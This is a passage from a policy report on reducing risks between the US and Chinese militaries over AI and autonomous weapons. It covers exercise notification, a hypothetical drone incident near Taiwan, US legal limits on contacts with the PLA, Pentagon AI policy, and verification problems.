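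Xiao doubts that such measures can go far under present conditions. Xiao argues that the two countries are caught in a security dilemma over AI and that "rebuilding basic mutual trust is the only viable path forward." Xiao points to American export controls, investment screening and restrictions on Chinese firms, which Beijing sees as attempts to hold back China's development. Before the two sides turn to detailed military measures, Xiao wants them to stop treating the competition as zero-sum, identify the areas too sensitive for cooperation, and exchange safety principles and good practice in less sensitive ones.

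Rivals can agree on risk-reduction measures before they trust each other, so Xiao's sentence about trust, taken literally, puts things in the wrong order. The Soviet Union and the United States set up their hotline eight months after nearly going to war over Cuba, and their navies agreed on rules in 1972 because they did not trust each other's captains. Xiao also traces the security dilemma to uncertainty about intentions, which notification is supposed to reduce. But Xiao's position is less rigid than the sentence about trust suggests, because Xiao asks for concrete measures and incremental adjustments and wants official channels to stay open during crises. Xiao is also right that some minimum of trust is necessary, since a notice from a government that routinely lies is useless.

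The paper uses "red lines" in two senses, which makes the discussion harder to follow. Sun means military applications of AI that both countries should ban, while Xiao means sensitive subjects on which the two countries should not expect to cooperate.

### A drone swarm near Taiwan

A hypothetical exercise shows what notification and human authorization would each contribute. The PLA launches 200 drones from ships east of Taiwan, 30 nautical miles from a US destroyer. The drones, some of them armed, divide a search area among themselves without an operator steering each one. Because of a software fault, twelve of them treat the destroyer's position as part of their search area and fly toward it at 90 knots, which would bring them to the ship in 20 minutes.

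**With neither measure in place**, the destroyer's captain doesn't know whether this is an exercise. The captain radios the nearest Chinese ship, whose officers are still trying to find out why the drones turned, and gets no answer. The destroyer shoots down four of the drones. The others classify the gunfire as an attack, and their software allows them to fire back. Two hit the ship and kill nine sailors, although neither government ordered any of this.

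**Notification alone.** Two days earlier, the PLA sent the exercise's location and hours, the number of drones and a promise to keep them 15 miles from foreign ships. The captain therefore recognizes the swarm and can see that twelve drones are about to break a stated limit, which looks more like a fault than an attack. The captain also knows whom to call. But a nervous captain might still shoot, and the drones would still fire back.

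With **human authorization alone**, the swarm surprises the captain, who shoots down four drones. The pledge doesn't prevent this, because a person authorized the shots. But the remaining drones must now wait for a Chinese officer to authorize any return fire. The officer can see on a screen that the drones had strayed, and can refuse, in which case China has lost four drones and nobody has died. But if the officer sees only that an American ship is destroying Chinese drones, the officer may well approve.

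With both measures in place, the captain probably calls before shooting, and if the captain doesn't, a person still has to approve the response. Under Kahl's proposal, the PLA would also give a readout on safety lessons afterward. It might admit that a group of drones had strayed, but it probably wouldn't explain the fault in detail, because that would help the US Navy confuse the next swarm.

A country planning an attack could also send a false notice so that its enemy expects an exercise. Suppose the captain thinks there is a 1 percent chance that a swarm this close is the start of an attack. Suppose also that China announces 95 percent of its real exercises and would send a false notice before half of its attacks. After receiving a notice, the captain should lower the chance of an attack to about 0.5 percent. If no notice came, the captain should raise it to about 9 percent. A notification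 agreement would thus make announced swarms slightly less alarming but unannounced ones much more alarming, so forgetting to send a notice could cause a crisis.

Taiwan is also a difficult place to begin. When the Chinese ambassador, Xie Feng, named four "red lines" in July 2026, he listed Taiwan first, according to Robson in Stars and Stripes. (Red lines here are subjects on which Washington should not challenge Beijing, a third meaning of the phrase.) Beijing might see a private notice to the Americans as asking permission to use waters it regards as its own, and Taipei might take an American acknowledgment as consent. The text could state that a notice affects nobody's claims, but trying the procedure first in the open Pacific would be easier.

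### Rules that a neighbor can check

In January 2021, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement" for CNAS, based partly on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. It would govern the behavior of autonomous craft, which neighboring ships can observe, rather than their software. It could also provide for sharing information about deployments in disputed areas and for talks between the militaries, possibly with a hotline for incidents.

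They found another precedent in maritime prize law, which dates from the twelfth century and governed whom ships could attack and capture in wartime. Warships and privateers, private ships licensed to raid enemy trade, could not contact their governments once at sea, so they needed fixed rules on markings, the use of force and the safety of crews. An autonomous boat without a radio link is in a similar position.

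Submarines in the First World War could not follow prize law without surfacing, which exposed them to attack, and the result was unrestricted submarine warfare. Horowitz and Scharre conclude that the best rules are ones that a country harms itself by breaking. A minimum distance between uncrewed craft looks durable by that standard, since neither navy gains much from collisions. Kahl's requirement for human authorization looks weaker in a serious crisis, when a boat that can't fire without a radio link would, like the submarine, be exposed to attack by following the rule.

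A country could also act alone by announcing how its autonomous craft will behave. Horowitz and Scharre give the example of a craft that fires only if fired upon. They argue that if every country adopted this "shoot-second posture", the result could be stable. But the drones that hit the destroyer near Taiwan were following such a rule, and Blue's patrol boat was supposed to fire only on attackers when it mistook a launch for an attacker. The posture's safety depends on how well the machine judges when an attack has begun. Kahl's pledge doesn't depend on that judgment, which makes it safer but also more demanding for a navy.

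Horowitz and Scharre are more doubtful about marking autonomous craft with paint, lights or radio signals. A light that means "autonomous" could be false, unlike the missiles a fighter pilot reveals by tipping a wing. Many craft also switch between modes, and even their own operators have misunderstood which functions were automatic. Horowitz and Scharre also suggest off-limits areas, such as airline routes and waters that two countries both claim. Incidents are most likely in disputed waters, but a government would fear that keeping its drones out would weaken its claim.

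### Existing agreements and unanswered calls

Any new rules would add to several existing arrangements. The Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998 provides for regular meetings between officers about safety at sea and in the air. A 2014 memorandum sets rules of behavior for encounters between ships, and the two militaries added an annex for aircraft in 2015. A second 2014 memorandum covers notice of major military activities, though each side decides what to announce. The Defense Telephone Link, agreed in 2008, directly connects the two defense ministries, and another 2015 annex covers its use in a crisis.

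The two militaries already have a notification mechanism, a set of rules for encounters and a phone line. They lack provisions for uncrewed craft because they wrote the rules with captains and pilots in mind. They could add these provisions in an annex, as they did for aircraft in 2015, without negotiating a new agreement.

These arrangements have a mixed record at best. In December 2016 a Chinese navy ship picked up an American underwater drone near the US survey vessel that was about to recover it, and China returned it five days later. The Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of US aircraft in the two years to the autumn of 2023, more than in the previous decade. American officials reported fewer after Biden and Xi met that November, although the rules had not changed. This suggests that orders from China's leaders affect its pilots' behavior more than the memorandum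 does.

Political disputes have also interrupted the talks. China suspended the maritime consultations in 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, according to the South China Morning Post. The working group, which had last met in December 2021, did not meet again until spring 2024, in Honolulu (VOV World). By contrast, the United States and the Soviet Union still held their yearly naval meeting after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

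Phone calls have worked less well. After a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near Hainan in 2001, US diplomats spent hours trying to reach a Chinese official who would talk to them. Kurt Campbell, Biden's coordinator for Asia, said in 2021 that the hotlines had rung for hours in empty rooms. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defense minister declined a call from Lloyd Austin, the US defense secretary, even though the telephone link had had a crisis procedure for more than seven years.

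Chinese officers may lack authority to say anything until the party leadership has settled its position, which takes time. They may also refuse calls to show anger. More equipment would not solve either problem. In the Taiwan example, the captain had 20 minutes, but an answer that required a decision in Beijing would probably have come the next day.

Working-level contacts have been steadier since 2024. Officers held their maritime talks in Qingdao in November 2024, the same month that China's defense minister refused to meet Austin. *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks* (Robertson, 2024) described the refusal as the first such breakdown in a year. The maritime group met in Shanghai in April 2025 and in Hawaii that November, as the two countries restored military contacts after months of trade tension, according to Baird Maritime's *US, China held maritime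 security talks in Hawaii, Chinese Navy says*. It met again in Honolulu in May 2026, with the US Coast Guard taking part. U.S. Indo-Pacific Command (2026) described those discussions as "between operators".

The latest round took place in Shanghai from November 18 to 20, 2026. Officers reviewed the past year's experience with the rules of behavior and agreed on an agenda for 2027, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. hold military maritime consultative agreement working group meeting* (2026). Neither that account nor the published accounts of the year's other military talks mention AI.

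The United States and China still want different things despite regular meetings. At the Shanghai talks in April 2025, the Americans wanted fewer "unsafe and unprofessional" actions by Chinese ships and aircraft, while the Chinese objected to American surveillance and drills near their coast (AP's *US and Chinese military officials hold talks on maritime security*). By contrast, the American and Soviet navies had the same complaint about each other in 1972. A rule on safe distances would address the American complaint but not the Chinese one, because American drones would still be near China's coast. Chinese officials have compared such rules to giving a speeding driver a seat belt.

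The two militaries are negotiating a further agreement, a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention. During Xi's visit in September 2026, they agreed to conclude it "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported it alongside the separate channel for AI incidents. Pentagon and PLA officials met in Washington on November 2 and 3 and discussed additional channels and ways to communicate quickly, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026).

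By mid-November the negotiations were moving slowly. *США и Китай готовят меморандум для предотвращения военных инцидентов* (Церковный, 2026), a Russian summary of Hong Kong press reports, blamed disagreements within the US administration. The two sides had hoped to finish before their presidents met in Shenzhen later that month. If the report is right, this delay runs counter to the usual American account, in which the Pentagon waits for the PLA.

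### Why the PLA has held back on AI

Gregory Allen, a former director of strategy and policy at the Defense Department's Joint AI Center, disclosed in a 2022 commentary for CSIS that the department had twice asked the PLA to discuss the risks of military AI. The PLA refused both times to put the subject on the agenda. Chinese public figures, including Fu Ying and Zhou Bo, a PLA senior colonel who cited the 1972 agreement as a model, were calling for such talks in the same period, but their support did not reliably indicate what the PLA would do.

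Allen thought China had little reason to accept. It could already read about American safeguards, and it won praise for proposing dialogue without having to take part. The foreign ministry's statements at the UN could not make up for the PLA's absence, because the PLA does not answer to the ministry.

This is one American official's account of events more than four years ago. The PLA may have had reasons that Allen did not hear, such as having no policy to present. Xi has since accepted the Lima sentence on nuclear weapons and, by Bessent's account, a broader understanding about military decisions, so an officer who discussed the subject today would not be contradicting the leadership. But there is still no public sign that the PLA has discussed AI in its own meetings with the Pentagon.

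Another obstacle is a long-standing Chinese argument that transparency favors the stronger side. A stronger country can deter its rival by showing its forces, while a weaker one relies on the rival's uncertainty. The argument makes sense for nuclear weapons, since China has far fewer than the United States. It is less convincing for drones, since China makes most of the world's small commercial ones. *From Pandemic to Purges* (Saunders and King, 2026) reports that the PLA included uncrewed systems in several 2025 exercises with foreign militaries, which let it show off Chinese technology. If PLA leaders come to believe they are ahead, the same argument would favor showing the Americans more.

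Purges have left fewer Chinese officers who could agree to any measures. Saunders and King, using a US National Defense University database, report that investigators have removed five of the six military members of the Central Military Commission. Officers under investigation usually may not travel abroad or meet foreigners. The PLA's senior-level meetings with foreign militaries fell from 86 in 2024 to 53 in 2025, and those held overseas fell from 43 to 18.

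The defense minister, Dong Jun, conducted 43 of the 53. Unlike earlier defense ministers, Dong is not a member of the commission, so he has less standing to commit the army to a new practice. Saunders and King expect senior meetings to stay below normal levels until the party names permanent replacements, probably by its congress in the autumn of 2027. Lower-ranking contacts, such as the regular maritime talks, have suffered less. Still, Chinese officers who have watched colleagues disappear are unlikely to propose telling the Americans about drone exercises in advance.

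### The Pentagon's more hopeful account

In late July 2026, however, Alvaro Smith, the US deputy assistant defense secretary responsible for China, said that the relationship between the two militaries was "stronger than it has been in years" (Smith, in *DASW Smith Remarks On U.S.-China Defense Relations at the PRC Embassy*). Robson reported this as a statement about communication, which is slightly narrower than what Smith said, although Smith also claimed progress in repairing a "once-broken" channel.

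Smith was speaking at a Chinese embassy reception for the PLA's 99th anniversary, where a guest was unlikely to complain about unanswered calls, and Smith's job includes building the relationship. But recent contacts give the claim some support. The maritime group has met twice a year since Trump returned to office, Hegseth has spoken with Dong by secure video and in person, and the crisis communication group held its fourth meeting in November. Chen Xi, a Chinese defense ministry spokesperson, said in Xinhua's *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S* (2026) that the two sides had discussed how to avoid misunderstanding and miscalculation.

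These are all scheduled meetings in a period when relations were improving. The earlier arrangements also worked in such periods but failed in 2022 and 2023, when the two sides needed them. Smith said the Defense Department wants communication to endure "regardless of broader strategic dynamics". That is the right standard, but nothing since 2024 has tested it as severely as the balloon did. A memorandum that named the officer who must answer a call, and let that officer speak before Beijing had settled on a position, would help more in the 20 minutes before the drones arrived than several more rounds of talks.

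## What the US armed forces and the Defense Department will accept

Section 1201 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2000 limits contacts between the US armed forces and the PLA. The Defense Department has to consider this law before an American officer can discuss a faulty drone with a Chinese counterpart. Congress passed it in 1999, after learning that China had obtained American nuclear weapons technology through espionage. According to the Heritage Foundation's *Why Caution Is Needed in Military Contacts with China*, the US government had also been letting PLA officers see warships, exercises and military manuals.

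### What officers may discuss with the PLA

The law, in the notes to Title 10 of the U.S. Code, forbids the secretary of defense to authorize any contact that would create a national security risk through "inappropriate exposure" to any of 12 areas. These include nuclear operations, surveillance and reconnaissance, space operations, experiments related to "a transformation in warfare", classified information, access to the department's laboratories, and a catch-all, "other advanced capabilities of the Armed Forces". The law does not forbid other contact, and it exempts search-and-rescue and humanitarian operations and exercises.

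AI is not on the list, but the catch-all surely covers a targeting system or an armed drone. An officer may still discuss such a system if the conversation reveals nothing harmful. The law therefore applies to talks on AI safety but does not forbid them. The secretary has a good deal of discretion, because the law does not define "inappropriate". The department evidently thought such talks could be lawful when it twice asked the PLA to discuss the risks of military AI.

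The law also applies only to contacts between the armed forces and representatives of the PLA, so it does not cover diplomats or retired generals at Track II meetings. It is less clear whether it covers a serving American officer who meets a professor from a PLA university at a Track 1.5 meeting, and the officer's superiors would probably want a lawyer's opinion first.

The table applies the law's wording to proposals from the unofficial talks. These readings are inferences, not official rulings.

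| Proposed activity | Likely position under section 1201 |
|---|---|
| Comparing definitions or published testing rules | Lawful, since the PLA can already read them |
| Giving the time, place and size of a drone exercise | Lawful, and the 2014 notification memorandum offers a model |
| Calling the PLA about a drone that has strayed | Lawful if the caller keeps to what happened |
| Letting PLA officers watch a drone swarm | Doubtful, unless the Americans hide the swarm's tactics |
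| Handing over failure logs or test scores | Probably unlawful for a weapon still in service |
| Opening a weapon's software to Chinese inspectors | Unlawful in almost any case |
| Searching together for sailors after an accident | Exempt |

Congress also imposed sanctions in 1990, after the Tiananmen Square crackdown, that still prohibit export licenses to China for items on the US Munitions List, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Military-to-Military Relations* (2021). American export rules treat technical data about weapons much like the weapons themselves, and they apply to private citizens as well as officers. An engineer who explained at a Track II meeting how a particular drone's software fails could break the law, which is one reason for such meetings to use invented cases.

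The fiscal year 2010 defense act required the department to report to Congress on its contacts with the PLA and its strategy for them. China took part in disaster-relief drills at RIMPAC, a large American-led naval exercise, in 2014 and 2016. The fiscal year 2019 act then barred China from the exercise unless it met conditions that included four years of helping to stabilize the region. Congress can evidently tighten the rules when it dislikes the PLA's conduct, and a secretary who approves a new exchange on AI has to expect questions about it.

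Chinese officers resent section 1201. Zhou Bo of the PLA's Academy of Military Science wrote for China-US Focus in 2015 that nothing else had done comparable long-term damage to relations between the two militaries. However, the two 2014 memoranda, on notification and encounters, came 15 years after the law, so the law leaves room for the kind of measure that the unofficial talks mostly propose. It is a much greater obstacle to inspections and joint technical work.

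Erickson (2019), a defender of the law, argued in *US China Military to Military Relations* that anyone who wants to loosen its restrictions should have to prove the case, and that American policy should begin with "first, do no harm". He still recommended openness in areas that help to prevent incidents between nearby forces, including crisis communication and procedures for keeping them apart.

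### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Defense Department's main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before development and again before fielding, unless it qualifies for an exemption. Cyber weapons are exempt, as are some operator-supervised defenses that must react to incoming attacks within seconds.

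The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a human "in the loop", though people often assume it does. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* made this point about the earlier version. The 2023 rewrite grew from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart and a working group to guide officials, but Breaking Defense reported that it imposed no major new limits. Michael Horowitz was the official responsible for the rewrite. Two years earlier, he and Paul Scharre had proposed the "international autonomous incidents agreement".

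The key phrase has no formal definition. In 2016 the US mission to the UN said this was deliberate, because the right amount of judgment depends on the weapon and its surroundings. Under the directive, a weapon counts as semi-autonomous only if an operator has selected a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a case this leaves open. Suppose a brigade sends a drone swarm after such a formation, and the tanks scatter before the drones arrive 20 minutes later. The directive does not settle whether the drones may hunt for the tanks one by one.

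An American negotiator could offer China the directive's definitions and review procedure without requiring the armed forces to change anything. Kahl's proposed pledge, that a person must authorize any use of weapons in peacetime encounters, would require more. A person would have to approve the shot itself, while the directive lets an officer exercise judgment by deciding where and when to send a weapon that will choose its own targets.

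The department may be about to change the directive. On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the department until September 3 to issue an update and ordered yearly reviews after that. In the week of the deadline, the Washington Examiner's opinion article *Trump's AI mandate* still treated the update as pending, and no revised text appears to have become public since. The department could have finished one without releasing it, so the 2023 text is only a provisional guide to what the armed forces would accept.

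A week after Trump signed the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the risks of a rapid rewrite. He asked how the department would protect American troops and allies if the new version shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to use their judgment (Gallego, 2026).

The Senate Armed Services Committee wants to put much of the existing policy into law. Its draft defense act for fiscal year 2027, finished in June, repeats the phrase about human judgment and explains what it means in practice. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The system would have to record how it selected targets, and the department would have to keep a central record of failures, unintended behavior and near misses.

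That central record would help in talks with China, though the committee did not propose it for that reason. A military that records its near misses in one place can decide which kinds to report to a rival and find the facts quickly when the rival calls. The Republican majority accepted text that came largely from Democrats, so the idea has support in both parties. But the draft also urges the department to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and AI, and Congress can still change any of it before it becomes law.

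Congress had already tightened its oversight somewhat. The act for fiscal year 2026 gave it more information about the department's use of autonomous weapons, including the legal analysis behind it, according to Lawfare. The act also created a steering committee of senior Pentagon officials to set policy on the risks of advanced AI, the Institute for Law & AI reports. That committee could plausibly prepare a military position for talks with Beijing, but its reported mandate does not mention China.

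### A strategy built on speed

On January 9, 2026, the Defense Department, by then called the Department of War, issued Hegseth's AI strategy in a memo that opens with the heading "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance" (Department of War 2026). Hegseth said of the strategy in a speech that "Speed wins; speed dominates", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. He gave the department's chief AI office 30 days to define "deployment velocity metrics" for its leading projects and required reports at least monthly after that. He also promised a "wartime approach to people and policies that block this progress". Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said that "speed defines victory in the AI era", according to ExecutiveGov.

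The department's leaders made these statements themselves, so the emphasis on speed is explicit, but its effect on risk reduction has to be inferred. A program manager whose superiors measure deployment speed every month has a strong reason to resist a rule that adds months of trials. A minimum testing period agreed with China would therefore probably fail, as would the white paper's recommendation of "caution, pause, and review". An exchange of testing principles would not delay any project, so the strategy gives nobody an obvious reason to block it.

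The passage that Defense One (2026) quotes from the strategy's section "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism" is about diversity policies and "ideological 'tuning'" of AI models, not weapons that fire at the wrong target. The section's title is therefore easy to misread as a rejection of safety work. Trump's June memorandum requires national security agencies to use AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and correct it when necessary.

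The memorandum also gave the department and the intelligence agencies 120 days, until early October, to submit standard methods for testing national security AI, and it allows for publishing them "where appropriate". If the department publishes them, American experts could show them to the PLA without needing anything declassified. The department would still have to carry out the tests. The administration's latest budget request would cut the office of the department's director of operational testing by two-thirds, although the Senate draft would give that office more duties.

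The armed forces will soon have many more machines to test. On September 30, days after Xi's visit to Washington, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed the adoption of drones and robots throughout the forces. DefenseScoop's *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command to fuse and enhance military drone* (2026) reports that the command is to link front-line operators with companies so they can adapt quickly. The planning team's November 30 memo schedules the command to start operating on October 1, 2027, and says the department will send Trump its choice of commander by January 7. If Congress does not pass the necessary legislation, the memo says, the secretary can delegate existing powers (DefenseScoop's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026)).

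The command's approved mission mentions cheap uncrewed systems, "persistent combat power" and winning the "cost exchange", meaning that American drones should cost less than what they destroy. Its published description does not include rules for encounters with Chinese drones, but a single drone headquarters might make such rules easier to carry out. At present, a notice about drone exercises would have to cover several services' separate efforts, and a four-star commander could at least require them all to use the same form.

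### The dispute with Anthropic

The January strategy also ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into its contracts for AI services, which would require companies to let the military use their models for anything the law permits. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused contract changes that removed its safeguards against mass surveillance inside the United States and fully autonomous weapons. In February and March 2026 the Pentagon responded with what the Arms Control Association called "unprecedented coercive actions" against the company, and a legal battle followed.

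Trump's June memorandum made the department's position general policy. No company may have the ability to disable or restrict an AI system that American forces depend on, or to change it materially without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate this policy, with waivers of up to a year where national security requires them. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* says that observers largely consider this rule a response to the Anthropic dispute.

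The department has a serious argument that a commander who plans an operation around software needs to know it will work on the day, and that a supplier's lawyers must not be able to withdraw it halfway through. Elected officials and the chain of command, not companies, answer for the use of force. Anthropic's supporters can reply that a supplier may decide what to sell, and that "any lawful use" is a weak limit because law and policy on autonomous weapons have large gaps. The directive is department policy, so the department can rewrite it.

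The dispute is only partial evidence of what the Pentagon would accept in talks with China. The Pentagon objected to a private company limiting its choices. In an agreement with Beijing, the president would be limiting them, as commander in chief and in return for something. The department insists on obeying the chain of command, so it could hardly object in principle to his order. But it did fight hard to remove a restriction on fully autonomous weapons. Even if it only wanted to keep the option and had no plans to use Claude in such weapons, its officials would be unlikely to volunteer for a pledge to China that gave up that option.

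The clearest lesson is that any measure that let a foreign government delay, inspect or switch off an American system would face a much stronger form of the same objection.

### Two things an inspector cannot tell apart

The department also has a practical reason to doubt promises about military AI, since it could not check whether China was keeping them. This is Kahl's double-distinguishability problem, in which civilian AI looks like military AI and a drone with AI looks like one without it.

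The idea draws on *Dual Use Deception*, a study of technology in general by the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe. Almost every technology has both civilian and military uses, so they argue that dual use alone cannot explain why states manage to limit some weapons and not others. They look at two properties. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell the military use from the civilian one. Integration is how deeply the technology is embedded in the armed forces and the civilian economy.

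If the two uses look alike, an inspector has to look very closely to catch a violation. If the technology is part of everything else, an inspector who looks closely will also see a great deal unrelated to the agreement. States can usually tolerate one of these difficulties, but when both are present, any inspection strict enough to catch cheating will also expose secrets.

Biology is a familiar example. War on the Rocks points out that a fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological agents, in a building full of unrelated commercial secrets. The same article places the large computing clusters that train advanced AI somewhere in between, because outsiders can look for thousands of advanced chips in one place.

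The software in a drone is harder to verify than either. Suppose the United States and China promised that no armed drone would fire without a person's approval. An inspector couldn't tell from the airframe, camera and processor whether a drone kept the promise, because a drone that keeps it needs all three and the rule exists only in the code. Reading the code would show which ships the drone can recognize, at what distance, and how it copes with jamming, all of which a rival would want to know. A technician could also load different code an hour after the inspector left.

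Sometimes even a weapon's code would not be enough to tell whether it is autonomous. Just Security describes the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril that can apparently find and track targets by itself. According to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, an operator still makes the final decision to attack. If so, the difference between an autonomous and a semi-autonomous weapon lies partly in the crew's instructions, which a commander can change by radio.

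Civilian use also makes military AI hard to limit. A model that identifies ships in satellite pictures can help a port manage traffic or a navy choose targets, and it may be trained on the same pictures for either use. An agreement to limit such models would need inspectors in ordinary companies. It would also cover suppliers the Pentagon now depends on, since under the June memorandum, agencies must adapt commercial AI wherever they can.

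All this is a stronger objection to promises about what is inside a system than to rules on visible behavior, such as safe distances. Notification falls somewhere between the two. If China promised to announce "AI-enabled" exercises and then held one without notice, it could say that a person had been steering every drone, and the US Navy might be unable to prove otherwise. The two governments could avoid this argument by announcing every exercise with more than, say, 50 uncrewed craft, whether or not AI is involved, because the craft can be counted from a satellite or a passing ship.

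### From the Political Declaration to the 2026 summit

In February 2023 the State Department launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in The Hague, a set of public principles that the US government wrote and endorsed. Governments that endorse it say they will review the legality of military AI, have senior officials oversee its most consequential uses, test it throughout its life and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The declaration is not binding, and it adds little to what Directive 3000.09 already required of American forces. Nearly 60 governments, including most US allies but not China, had endorsed it by the end of 2024.

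The first version also called for human control over actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear weapons. The final version, from November 2023, left that out, perhaps to attract more governments. China still did not endorse it, but agreed to a narrower sentence on nuclear weapons in Lima a year later.

By 2026, the United States was also refusing to endorse texts of this kind. That February, about 35 of the roughly 85 governments at the summit on responsible military AI in A Coruña, Spain, joined the closing declaration, but the United States and China did not. China had backed the first summit's call to action in 2023 but declined the second summit's document in 2024, which the United States supported.

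The present administration's refusal of the Spanish text suggests that it sees little benefit in signing general statements on military AI alongside dozens of other governments. The refusal did not cancel the American declaration of 2023, and it doesn't show that the armed forces had stopped following its principles. The administration was more willing to deal with Beijing alone. Seven months after A Coruña, it agreed to the incident channel, and by Bessent's account Trump later accepted that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI. The A Coruña summit is therefore better evidence about the future of multilateral declarations than about a narrow arrangement between the two militaries.

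The American side has weakened its position by letting its policy on military AI become uncertain. CNAS (2026) argued in May that an established policy lets American diplomats speak clearly and promote responsible behavior without constraining US capabilities. That was a good argument when diplomats could hand over the directive and the declaration, but it is weaker while the department is rewriting the directive and officials can't be sure that the passage they quote will remain.

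### The case for keeping a free hand

Serving officials have mostly defended speed in general terms and have said much less about particular proposals from the unofficial talks. The military's objections to those proposals therefore have to be inferred from official policy, the demands of combat and the arguments of outside skeptics. Together, these make a stronger case against the measures than supporters sometimes admit.

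The most important factor is time. A missile flying at 1,000 meters a second that appears over the horizon 30 kilometers from a ship will arrive in 30 seconds. If 20 appear together, an officer who must approve each shot has 1.5 seconds for each. No navy would accept that, which is why the directive exempts some defensive systems from senior review. Kahl's pledge applies only to peacetime encounters, but everyone will still think it is peacetime when the first salvo of a war arrives.

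Jamming is another problem for a rule that every shot needs a remote operator. In Ukraine's attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, the drones carried enough AI to adjust their flight after losing contact with their pilots. Ukrainian intelligence says Russia has used a drone that can find and attack targets with no radio link. In a war over Taiwan, the PLA would try to cut American links in the first minutes, and forces that had trained for years under such a rule might find their drones useless.

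A promise would also bind the two sides unequally. Members of Congress, journalists and unhappy engineers would probably expose an American violation, and the records that the Senate committee wants would help them. The PLA faces no comparable scrutiny. If neither side can inspect the other's software, the United States could keep its promise while China secretly broke it. CNAS supports talks but concedes that Beijing's poor record on earlier commitments, including a 2015 cybersecurity deal, is a reason for vigilance.

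The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China*, written before the May 2026 summit between Trump and Xi, welcomes a dialogue but warns that productive talks can drift into binding constraints, which hurt a party that honors them and help one that doesn't. Its title advises talking but not signing anything. Skeptics quoted by the Congressional Research Service think that contacts with the PLA already favor China, because the American military is stronger and more open and the PLA learns more from each meeting than it reveals. They would suspend any exchange that doesn't give the United States enough in return.

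### What notification would cost

Most of these objections apply to limits on how weapons work, and much less to telling the other side when an exercise will take place or calling when a drone goes astray. A notice doesn't slow down a missile defense system or disable a jammed drone. If China doesn't send its own notices, the United States can stop sending them the next day and will have lost very little. A military that gives up a capability under a weapons limit, however, may need years to rebuild it.

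Notifying the PLA of a drone exercise would also sacrifice less secrecy than it seems. An exercise with dozens of drones and several ships is hard to hide from Chinese satellites, and governments routinely warn pilots and sailors to stay out of areas where they plan to fire weapons. A notice to the PLA would add the number of craft and the distance they should keep from foreign ships, but it would not have to include what the drones are practicing.

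Washington's record supports this reply. The first Trump administration took a more competitive approach to China than its predecessors, but the Congressional Research Service found that its Defense Department stayed committed to military contacts and focused them more on reducing risk. Alvaro Smith's call in July 2026 for lasting communication also supports it. None of these officials was speaking about drones, but a department that wants its officers to answer the phone about a collision between ships would presumably want the same for a collision between uncrewed boats.

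Giving notice has drawbacks, however. Surprise matters in some exercises, especially those meant to practice a response to an invasion of Taiwan, and commanders would want to leave those out of the notices. The 2014 memorandum would let them, but an unannounced swarm would then look more alarming than it does now. Somebody would also have to write the notices, and a wrong one could be worse than none. The new command is supposed to help front-line units adapt their drones quickly. If that includes frequent software changes, headquarters may not know well enough how a swarm will behave to promise that it will keep its distance.

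The reply is also weaker for the more ambitious measures. Requiring human authorization of every shot would sacrifice real military capability, and so would promising to stay out of China's nuclear command networks. Supporters of these measures have to argue that the safety gained is worth the capability lost.

The department could test notification, at least, before settling the argument. It could announce the dates, area and number of craft for one drone exercise in the open Pacific under the 2014 memorandum. Section 1201 would probably allow this, and the directive would not need to change. The armed forces could then judge from experience whether the PLA had learned anything that should have been kept secret.

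## The 2024 Geneva talks and the division of authority in Washington

The Defense Department could announce a drone exercise with little help from the rest of the government. Shared definitions, an exchange on testing or a procedure for AI incidents would also involve the White House, the State Department, the Commerce Department and several other agencies, which would have to settle on a common position before reaching an agreement with China. American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva on May 14, 2024. They planned a second round but did not hold it before Biden left office.

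### What the presidents had promised

When Biden and Xi met in Woodside, California, in November 2023, they affirmed that experts from their governments should meet to address the risks of advanced AI, but they did not specify which experts or which risks.

Even this had taken some effort. Julian Gewirtz, a former senior director for China on Biden's National Security Council, recalled in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that Beijing first gave the Americans "the cold shoulder". It was unhappy about US export controls and did not want to discuss safety in the middle of a competition. It came around once it saw that other countries expected the two powers to show leadership and that it had little to lose by talking. If so, it may also have expected little from the meeting. Gewirtz credited official persistence and did not mention unofficial talks, which is another reason to be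 cautious about the claim that Track II put AI on the summit agenda.

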